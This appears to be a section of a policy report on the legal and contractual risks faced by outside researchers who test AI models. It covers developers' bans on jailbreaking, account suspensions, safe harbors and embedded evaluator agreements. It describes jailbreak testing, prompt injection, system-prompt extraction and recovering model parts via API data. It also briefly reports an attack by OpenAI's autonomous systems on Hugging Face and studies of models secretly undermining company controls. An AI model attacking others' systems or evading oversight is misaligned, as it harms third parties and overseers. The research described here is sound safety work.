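All the surveys of technology and security researchers relied on volunteers, which can skew the results in either direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. People who have received a threat are more likely to answer a survey about threats, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But people who have left the field won't see the survey, and the most frightened may not answer. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, noncitizen members of CITR had refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field, and many members no longer signed in at its events. A survey by CITR could therefore miss some of the people the policy affected most.

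Researchers could count the studies published before and after a lawsuit instead of relying on what people say. This would be difficult for X because the end of free API access and the suit against CCDH came only months apart, so either could explain a fall in the number of studies. The comparison might work better for methods that don't need the API, such as test accounts, but researchers would have to wait for the papers to appear and account for declining interest in the platform.

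Losing access to X certainly stopped some research on the platform, and fear of lawsuits was common among the people who studied it. Legal fear has stopped a substantial minority of security researchers from studying particular products, although most of those who received threats stood by their work. Some noncitizens have withdrawn from public work because of US immigration policy. The size of the effect on AI auditors is unknown. The experience of security researchers is probably the best guide, but it is imperfect because AI developers have more control over who can test their products.

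### Free lawyers, defense funds and insurance

Nonprofit lawyers provide much of the help available to researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute represented the NYU team and, with the group Protect Democracy, represents CITR. EFF was the only outside organization that respondents to the 2017 survey mentioned as a source of legal advice. Some law schools also run clinics where students, supervised by a lawyer, advise clients for free. These groups can take only a limited number of cases, and they have good reason to choose ones that could set a precedent. A researcher with an ordinary breach-of-contract dispute may be less likely to get a full defense than one whose case raises a new question about free speech.

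A brief consultation with a lawyer is much easier to get than a defense in court. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 73% of the people who had received legal threats had consulted a lawyer, although employers may have arranged some of those meetings. A few hours of advice may be enough to answer a threatening letter, while defending a lawsuit takes far more. Only about 8% of those who had received threats reported a lawsuit.

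An organization can also protect its members by suing in its own name, as CITR did. It could describe what had happened to "Member A" without identifying the person to the officials the member feared. The judge let the case proceed because the policy had damaged CITR's own work, so no frightened researcher had to become a plaintiff. Suing this way works well for challenging a government policy, but it does little for a researcher whom a company has sued by name.

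Defense funds pay for lawyers. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, started in 2023, helps people who face legal trouble over good-faith security research. Its focus on security research may leave out AI auditors who study biased answers, as may the Justice Department's policy on security research. Media Defence supports journalists' cases around the world. It surveyed people whose cases had closed in 2025 and received 23 responses from 14 countries, with strong feedback about its legal help. But a survey of people a fund has helped can't show how many others the fund turned away or how many never knew to ask.

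Liability insurance can cover legal fees and damages, and media policies typically cover claims such as defamation. A researcher has to buy the policy before the dispute begins, and insurers often exclude deliberate breaches of a contract or the law. Those exclusions could apply to anyone who knowingly uses test accounts or scrapes a site against its terms. Insurers can also raise the price or refuse to renew after a legal threat. Before collecting data, researchers who publish critical findings should therefore check whether their policy covers contract claims, anti-hacking claims and the cost of answering a subpoena.

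## Which threats reach people who test frontier models

People who test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same laws as people who test social media platforms. But they usually work through an account, under terms that prohibit many of their tests, so a developer can stop them by closing the account instead of going to court. Several developers have done this. No developer is publicly known to have sued someone for testing its model in good faith.

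### What the developers' terms prohibit

Safety testers often use jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block. The largest US developers all restrict jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumer use of ChatGPT, forbid bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without the company's authorization. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lets only the company's official red team and people with the company's written consent bypass safeguards. Google's terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, allow jailbreaking only within Google's own "safety and bug testing programs".

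| Developer | Date of terms | Reverse engineering and automated use | Building models from outputs | Who may bypass safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 2) | July 2023 | Users run the model themselves | Prohibited for other language models | Security researchers, at Meta's discretion |
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | Both prohibited for consumers | Prohibited for competing models | No exception in these terms |
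| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 | Both prohibited without authorization | Prohibited for competing models | Official red team, or anyone with written consent |
| Google | In force September 2026 | Reverse engineering prohibited for API users | Prohibited | Participants in Google's testing programs |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Reverse engineering prohibited; consumers may automate only through the API | Prohibited without authorization | Anyone Anthropic has authorized |

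The Meta row is historical and describes a model that anyone could download, under the policies that Longpre and colleagues examined in early 2024. They compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for closed accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by some of the same researchers, repeated their conclusion that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

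Anthropic and SpaceXSI now offer appeals too, but neither they nor OpenAI promise in their terms that an outsider will review the decision. The exceptions for testers have become more precise but not much easier to use. In January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* required the company's "official blessing" to bypass safeguards, where SpaceXSI now requires written consent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but a tester can't count on one because Google decides whether her work qualifies.

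Some tests violate a company's terms even without a jailbreak. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all require accurate account information, so a researcher who poses as a 15-year-old to check a chatbot's child safety features breaches their terms by signing up. OpenAI's consumer terms also prohibit automatically extracting outputs. A script that submitted thousands of election questions through the ChatGPT website would violate them, even if every question were harmless. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for businesses and API users prohibits only extraction that the service doesn't permit, so the rules on automation are stricter for the consumer version, which most people use.

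An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses even prohibited using tools to "benchmark" its services. Customers usually compare models by benchmarking them, or scoring them on a standard set of tasks. Read literally, the clause would have covered a simple speed test. OpenAI's consumer terms don't mention benchmarking.

The broadest clause is in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Users may not use the company's services for conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report of a safety failure could fit that description. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used the clause against a tester, but auditors still have reason to worry about it before they start work.

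X's own ban on jailbreaking took effect on January 15, 2026. PiunikaWeb reported that the clause also covers prompt injection, which means giving a model deceptive instructions that it treats as legitimate commands. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), X's terms govern the use of Grok inside X, so a researcher who tests Grok there may lose the account she also uses to study X or publicize her findings.

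### Actions against testers

Midjourney's account suspensions are the clearest early case. The company repeatedly closed the account of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown with the scientist Gary Marcus that its image generator could produce close copies of scenes from films. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney also blocked payment cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to sign up again. It changed its terms to warn that if users infringe others' copyrights and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Disney and Universal raised a similar concern to Southen's in June 2025, when they sued Midjourney over images of their characters.

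Longpre and colleagues also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were fair. They added that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This allows more research, but testers have to guess which studies will get their accounts suspended. Some researchers they spoke to had copied what earlier testers had done without being penalized, or chosen milder tests to be safe.

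In September 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, Ars Technica reported. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a Mozilla program that paid people for finding flaws in AI models.

The next year, in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. OpenAI told Wired that evaluating competitors' models was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. Anthropic replied that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools, and said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI is a rival and not an independent researcher, but the episode shows how easily one account can be used for both testing and competition.

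Jailbreakers have also lost places to share their work. Around the time X announced its ban, Reddit closed a forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT that had more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb saw the two actions as coordinated, but its only evidence was that they happened at about the same time. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site. The forum's users included people who wanted prohibited content as well as people who wanted to improve safety.

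Other testers have published damaging results about Grok without any known lawsuit. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" after tests of its mobile app, website and X account. In July, the security firm Mindgard showed that a jailbreak could make Grok create sexual and violent images. Grok's developer did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

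The lack of lawsuits is only mildly reassuring. A developer that can close a researcher's account has less need to sue, and suing would open its safety records to discovery. Private legal threats may never become public. SpaceXSI is also now an affiliate of X, which sued CCDH and Media Matters over their research.

### OpenAI's claim that the New York Times hacked ChatGPT

OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by the New York Times is the closest a developer has come in court to accusing a tester of hacking. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It attached examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing long passages almost word for word.

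In February 2024, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit and alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said that getting the results the Times cited took tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's hacking accusation as a sign that testers face real legal risk. The accusation shows how a developer may describe adversarial testing when the results are damaging. But OpenAI made it in a motion defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, and did not bring a hacking claim there. In April 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed without deciding whether the newspaper's prompts amounted to hacking.

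OpenAI's point about the number of attempts resembles X's complaint about Media Matters. If it took tens of thousands of attempts to make the model reproduce passages from the articles, ordinary users would rarely see them. But that would not explain how the model could reproduce the articles at all, which mattered more to the copyright claim.

### Why developers restrict testing

Developers often can't tell a test of a safeguard from an attempt to misuse the model, since both can involve rewording a refused request until it works.

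In 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of several users whose work resembled research on biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide summary of a New York Times report. One researcher had used an automatically generated account and reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. In another case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can have a legitimate medical purpose, and Anthropic said it could not tell whether the users' intentions were good or bad. It closed the accounts because the users had combined sensitive research with efforts to conceal it.

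Although these users were not testing Claude's safety, the case is a strong argument against exempting everyone who claims to be a researcher. A scientist with a dangerous plan could make the same claim, and a mistake could kill people. The argument is much weaker against exempting an auditor who gives her real name, explains her tests and reports what she finds.

If an auditor identifies her account to the developer, however, the developer could give it stricter safeguards than ordinary users get, and she might never notice. Some tests are therefore convincing only if the developer doesn't know who is running them. An outside body could check the auditor's identity and keep it from the developer until the test is over, though the developer would have to trust that body.

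### How measures against copying affect testers

Developers also want to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It happens even among US companies. Musk testified that xAI had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to *Elon Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Model Outputs*.

The rules against copying can reach ordinary research tools. Suppose an auditor collects 50,000 chatbot answers and uses them to train a small program that sorts refusals from compliant answers. The program doesn't compete with anyone's model, so OpenAI's ban on building competing models probably doesn't cover it. But Anthropic prohibits training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, and Google's ban isn't limited to competitors either. SpaceXSI's consumer policy mentions competing models, while the business version of its *Terms of Service*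 (2026) prohibits training any AI system on outputs unless the customer's order form allows it. The auditor could avoid the problem by sorting the answers by hand or using a program trained on other data, but either could take longer or work less well.

Measures against copying can also leave testers with less information. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using detailed API data on how likely a model was to choose each word. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The companies were right to fix the weakness, but Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous testing often needs the kind of data the attack used.

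OpenAI created a similar conflict when it hid o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A model's written reasoning can help a tester see why a safeguard failed, but it can also help a competitor train a rival model.

### An auditor who publishes a damaging result

Suppose an auditor opens a paid chatbot account in 2026 under her real name. Without asking permission, she tries 1,000 prompts by hand to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and 40 of them work. She sends the developer the prompts, allows 90 days to fix the problem, then publishes the failure rate without the prompts. A hospital chain reads her report and cancels its contract with the developer.

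The developer would probably close the auditor's account, and she would have little chance of reversing that in court. SpaceXSI's consumer terms, for example, let it suspend a user without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that she has broken the rules, and it normally owes her no refund. She could appeal to the company, but in the meantime she can't check whether it has fixed the flaw or test its next model. Anthropic's policy also forbids her colleagues from letting a banned person or organization use an account, so a ban on her employer could stop a whole team.

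She would have somewhat better protection as a business customer. Under its business terms, SpaceXSI usually gives a customer at least two business days to correct a problem before suspending access, except for problems such as an urgent security risk or repeated serious violations. The company can also end the contract for any reason, but must give 30 days' notice and refund prepaid fees for the unused period. Thirty days might be long enough to finish a test, but not to study how a model changes over a year.

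### Claims over how she tested

A hacking claim over her original tests would probably fail under *Van Buren*, as it would against the researcher who asked a chatbot about tenants' rights. Her prompts changed what the model wrote but did not take her into a part of the system that was closed to her. The developer could argue that each safeguard was a closed gate and that her prompts forced it open, but that argument would be stronger if she had tricked the model into giving her another customer's files.

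The auditor couldn't rely on *hiQ* or on Meta's loss to Bright Data, because she was logged in. CCDH defeated X's hacking claim partly because the servers it reached belonged to Brandwatch, but the auditor used the developer's own servers. As in the tenants' rights example, opening a new account after a ban would strengthen the hacking claim against her, and a claim under Section 1201 would probably fail.

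An auditor who extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions also risks being sued. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor for allegedly using prompts to get such instructions. Its claims included hacking, circumvention and theft of trade secrets. A dispute between competitors is a poor guide to how a court would treat a safety researcher, but the suit shows that companies will make these claims over prompts alone.

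Breach of contract is the developer's best claim, because the auditor accepted terms that prohibited jailbreaking and then jailbroke the model 40 times. It is unclear what she would owe for the breach.

The developer might ask for the revenue it lost from the hospital chain. CCDH defeated a similar claim partly because it could not have foreseen the loss when it signed up in 2019. An auditor who signs up in 2026 can't make that argument, since she knows a serious safety failure may drive away a developer's customers. If she uses Claude as a consumer, the mention of "reputational harms" in the terms makes the loss even easier to foresee.

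The First Amendment limit on damages helps her more, since the hospital chain left because of what she published. The limit applies regardless of when she signed up or whether the information was public. But Judge Breyer's ruling for CCDH doesn't bind other judges and is still on appeal.

The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 might also help. It generally voids standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. A tester could cite it against a clause on reputational harm or a ban on publishing benchmarks. It wouldn't excuse jailbreaking a model, and it might not protect the tester's employer, because it covers communications by individuals.

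The developer could more plausibly claim its direct costs. If engineers spent 200 hours investigating her prompts, at $150 an hour, it might ask for $30,000. She would reply that the flaw existed before she found it and that the developer needed to fix it anyway. Breyer found that there was little left to investigate in CCDH's case, and she could argue the same because she had given the developer her prompts.

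A tester might also get some help from Judge Alsup's ruling that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their outputs, so a ban on collecting those outputs resembles X's ban on scraping. But the ruling is little help to a tester accused of bypassing safeguards.

In a contract suit, a court would most likely find that she broke the terms, award small damages and perhaps order her not to test the product again without permission. This is uncertain because no court has decided such a case, and the result could depend on whose product she tested.

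OpenAI sends most disputes with consumers to private arbitration, under California law, after up to 60 days of informal negotiation. A user can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, so OpenAI could seek one against the auditor without waiting for an arbitrator. Arbitration might also weaken her First Amendment defense, because courts have generally treated it as private action, which the amendment doesn't restrict. She could still rely on the ordinary contract rule against damages for harm to reputation.

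SpaceXSI sends most users' disputes to courts in the same two Texas counties as X does. If a judge finds that arrangement unenforceable, the dispute goes to confidential arbitration, and other testers might never learn what happened.

The auditor should also look for indemnity clauses, which require one side of a contract to pay certain costs of the other. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover losses and legal fees arising from an actual or alleged breach. SpaceXSI has a similar clause, though not for European consumers, while OpenAI's applies only to users that are businesses or organizations, and only to claims by outsiders. If someone used the auditor's prompts to hurt people and the victims sued the developer, the developer might try to make her cover its costs. Courts might refuse to apply the clause that broadly. Anthropic and SpaceXSI generally cap their own liability to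 her at $100 or what she paid, whichever is greater, but set no matching limit on what she might owe them.

### Claims over what she published

If the auditor's figures are accurate, a suit for defamation or business disparagement should fail. The parties would probably argue about how often the safeguard fails. When Axios tried Mindgard's prompt, Grok repeatedly refused it, and Mindgard answered that repeated attempts can eventually work. Axios's result and Mindgard's answer could both be accurate. The auditor has a better defense because she reported 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, but she could still face a long case, as Media Matters has.

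She might also be subpoenaed without being sued. The Axios report mentions an ongoing lawsuit over Grok's images, and findings like hers could become evidence in such a case. Lawyers for either side might then ask for her notes, including her failed attempts. In a 2024 copyright case against OpenAI, a judge let the plaintiffs' lawyers withhold prompts they had tried but not used in the complaint, because preparing a case is protected legal work. An auditor working on her own couldn't claim that protection. SpaceXSI can ask its business customers for logs without a subpoena, since its terms require them to cooperate when it investigates a suspected breach.

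The risk of prosecution is greater for people who test image generators. Sexual images of children can be illegal to create or possess whatever the reason, and a tester may produce one while checking whether a safeguard works. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both report suspected child sexual abuse material to outside authorities. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that further testing of the Grok jailbreak would probably find "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". A developer's promise not to sue a tester over such an image wouldn't prevent prosecutors from bringing charges.

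### Open-weight models

Researchers can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it themselves, so the developer has no account to close and no record of their prompts. They can also keep an unchanged copy, which lets others repeat their tests years later. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that much of the outside research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly for these reasons.

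A hacking claim makes little sense when a researcher runs a downloaded model on her own computer. A contract claim is still possible, because most downloads come with a license. The Llama 2 license barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and it ended the rights of anyone who sued Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringed their copyright. Meta could not remotely delete a researcher's copy, but it could argue that she no longer had permission to use it. Open weights don't protect her from a suit over what she publishes, or from the law on illegal images.

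Testing open-weight models also can't replace testing the products most people use. A commercial chatbot may have filters that check a user's question before it reaches the model, and others that check the answer. When the chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. A researcher can learn from a downloaded model why a type of jailbreak works, but she still needs an account to find out whether it works on ChatGPT or Claude.

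## What companies have promised: safe harbors and access agreements

AI developers control the accounts that researchers need to test ChatGPT or Claude, but they can promise not to use that control against the researchers. Software companies have published such promises, called safe harbors, for security researchers for years. AI developers have been slow to extend them to other kinds of testing. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach and let a few chosen evaluators work inside their companies.

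### How a security safe harbor works

HackerOne runs programs through which organizations invite hackers to report security flaws, often for a reward known as a bug bounty. In 2022 it published a model safe harbor for its customers to adopt. The clauses are typical, and each deals with a different legal risk.

The company first declares that good-faith security research on its systems is authorized. Since liability under the CFAA depends on whether the researcher had permission, a company that grants it in advance gives up most of its hacking claim. The declaration may also help under Section 1201, because the exemption for security research covers computers whose operator has authorized the work. HackerOne's text then waives any of the company's terms of service that conflict with the research. Without the waiver, the company could authorize a test and still sue over a term that prohibited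 it.

The company also promises not to sue the researcher or report her to the authorities. The promise may not be a contract, since she may have given nothing in return, but American courts can hold people to promises that others reasonably relied on. It covers research done while the program is active. If the company changes its policy or is sold, it can withdraw the promise for future tests but should have trouble withdrawing it for tests already done.

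In return, the researcher has to meet conditions. HackerOne uses much the same definition of good-faith research as the Justice Department's charging policy, so she must be looking for a security flaw and trying to avoid harm. Companies usually also list the systems she may test and tell her to stop if she reaches other people's data. Many bounty programs forbid her to publish without permission, so she may be giving up her right to warn the public in exchange for legal protection.

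A company can't waive anyone else's rights. HackerOne's text acknowledges this, and adds that if someone else sues, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith. That could help the researcher in court, but it isn't a promise to pay her lawyers. This limit matters when research involves several companies' systems. X sued CCDH after it read tweets on Brandwatch's servers, and a promise from Brandwatch would not have prevented the suit. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, although they would find it hard to call access unauthorized when the computer's owner had authorized it.

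### Whether companies keep such promises

There is little evidence on whether companies keep their safe harbor promises. In 2017 the drone maker DJI announced a bug bounty before it had published full terms. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, reported that DJI had left secret keys and customers' data exposed. By his account, DJI confirmed that the bounty covered its servers and offered him $30,000, then sent a contract that he thought would silence him and a legal letter that mentioned the CFAA. He turned down the money and published his account. DJI said he had refused standard terms meant to protect confidential data. DJI had not published a safe harbor, so it didn't break one, but Finisterre learned the conditions only after he had handed over his findings.

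The US Defense Department has a better record. It has accepted reports from the public under a disclosure policy since 2016 and had received more than 50,000 by 2024. People would probably have stopped sending reports if doing so regularly got them into trouble.

No US court appears to have decided whether a researcher can use a published safe harbor to defeat a suit by the company that wrote it. Such suits seem to be very rare, which is encouraging, but companies that adopt safe harbors are also the ones least likely to sue, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a more hostile company would do if a researcher embarrassed it.

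### The 2024 proposal for AI

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt a safe harbor with legal and technical protections. More than 100 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

The legal safe harbor would broaden the kind already used for security research. Developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research into safety and trustworthiness as well as security, provided the researcher followed rules on disclosing flaws and protecting users. Testing a chatbot for racial bias would qualify, though it probably wouldn't under a promise limited to security.

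Several developers already had safe harbors for security research at that time. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This weakens the promise, because a company is most likely to doubt a researcher's good faith just after she has published something damaging. They also reported that OpenAI had widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear.

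Under the technical half of the proposal, developers would agree not to suspend researchers' accounts for testing that meets the conditions. Automated systems close many accounts before a person reviews them, so Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to make this work. An independent body, such as a university or a public research program, could vet researchers and vouch for them before they start. Or a researcher whose account had been closed could appeal to a reviewer outside the company and get an explanation.

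Developers would give up very little by promising not to sue good-faith testers, since they aren't known to have sued any. Exempting researchers from account closures would be a bigger commitment. Developers close accounts every day, often for good reasons, and an exemption would oblige them to pay for reviewers and accept some risk that an impostor gets through. They therefore have less reason to grant the exemption, even though researchers need it more than the promise not to sue.

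For the auditor described earlier, who got instructions for a dangerous chemical in 40 of 1,000 attempts, a legal safe harbor would defeat the developer's strongest claim, breach of contract. But she would still lose her account, so she couldn't check whether the developer had fixed the flaw. Adding a technical safe harbor would let her keep testing. Neither would help if someone hurt by the chemical sued her or if a prosecutor investigated her.

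### Flaw reports and HackerOne's AI framework

A year later, many of the same people set out what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that software security has established customs for reporting flaws, while people who find flaws in AI models often don't know whom to tell. Some post their findings on social media, and others tell only one company.

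The paper recommends a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce a problem and judge how serious it is. It asks developers to open disclosure programs that accept all kinds of flaws and protect the people who report them. It also proposes a coordination center to pass reports on to every company affected, because a weakness in one model often exists in others. Such shared flaws limit the 2024 proposal, since a safe harbor from OpenAI does not protect a researcher who then checks Claude or Grok for the same flaw. She would need a promise from each developer, and the conditions might conflict.

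In January 2026, HackerOne offered the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a common text for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to support researchers if others bring claims. It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. The framework deals mainly with the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and the exceptions to the terms may not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. It is unclear whether any developer of frontier models has adopted the framework.

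In practice, developers have preferred to approve individual projects. In August 2024, Anthropic invited selected testers to look for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Developers' general terms follow the same approach. Testers who get permission are well protected, but those who are refused, or who don't want the company to know what they are testing, have no protection.

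A safe harbor saves the researcher time and legal fees for as long as the company honors it, because she doesn't need a lawyer. It removes the legal threat from that company only. If the company disputes her good faith, she may have to litigate the question like any other defendant. A safe harbor also doesn't help with access unless it covers technical measures such as account suspensions.

### Testing under contract

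Developers have also long hired or invited outside organizations to test models before release. These agreements used to let the developer decide what testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators could publish noncommercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included anything produced by an unreleased model and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators published reports after review. But under these terms, it could have blocked a damaging report without the public learning that the report existed.

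Anthropic had a similar power over METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence of how Anthropic acted in this case. However, the review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and an evaluator who knows about a veto may write with it in mind.

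By the fall of 2026, many evaluators thought this kind of testing also came too late. Details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing the finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm inside the company before its release. Its risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with an account can't see.

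### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, but gave them less access and narrower rights to publish.

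The main change is in publication. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it kept a right to require narrow redactions.

For the first large report, METR was asked to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

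Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers would have learned far less under the old OpenAI contracts.

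In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

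Byrne's argument is stronger in principle. A rival can't learn from a document it never sees, and legislatures handle other secrets. Anthropic's worry is more reasonable if the committee can't guarantee that the document won't leak. Either way, Anthropic decides, because METR's agreement gives the public no right to the evidence and METR can't hand it over.

METR used its freedom to disagree. Alongside the assessment, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed one of Anthropic's own early warning thresholds. Anthropic let this criticism appear.

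### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly pledged employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, sent six people to OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls, and examining whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is assessing misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, in a six-week pilot due to start in early December. Goodfire analyzes what happens inside a model as it works, mainly to provide findings to OpenAI's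 own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

The published terms differ in detail:

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication | What the evaluator may disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | No veto; can redact non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
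| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement, affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

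OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had already published principles in September calling for time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but it is harder to justify for a finding nobody could exploit, such as a company's poor record-keeping.

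Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expected to deepen its assessments, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

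The rule about approved employees is the most concerning because someone who wanted to tell an outsider about a safety problem would have to do so with the company's knowledge. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. This requirement helps prevent office gossip from being published as fact, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a true but unwelcome statement. Apollo Research may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

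Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. This is a serious restriction, because internal models are a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside a company. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, so somebody above the company's managers will see them.

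### Payment, disputes and early endings

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Transluce and its staff are also taking no money for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. Under the earlier contracts, by contrast, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside evaluators, and some declined. OpenAI said then that no payment ever depended on the results.

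Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but somebody else then has to cover the salaries. A nonprofit with generous donors can afford that, but a university team or a small bias-testing group may not be able to lend a company several people for months. Auditors can also have ties to a company other than payment. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

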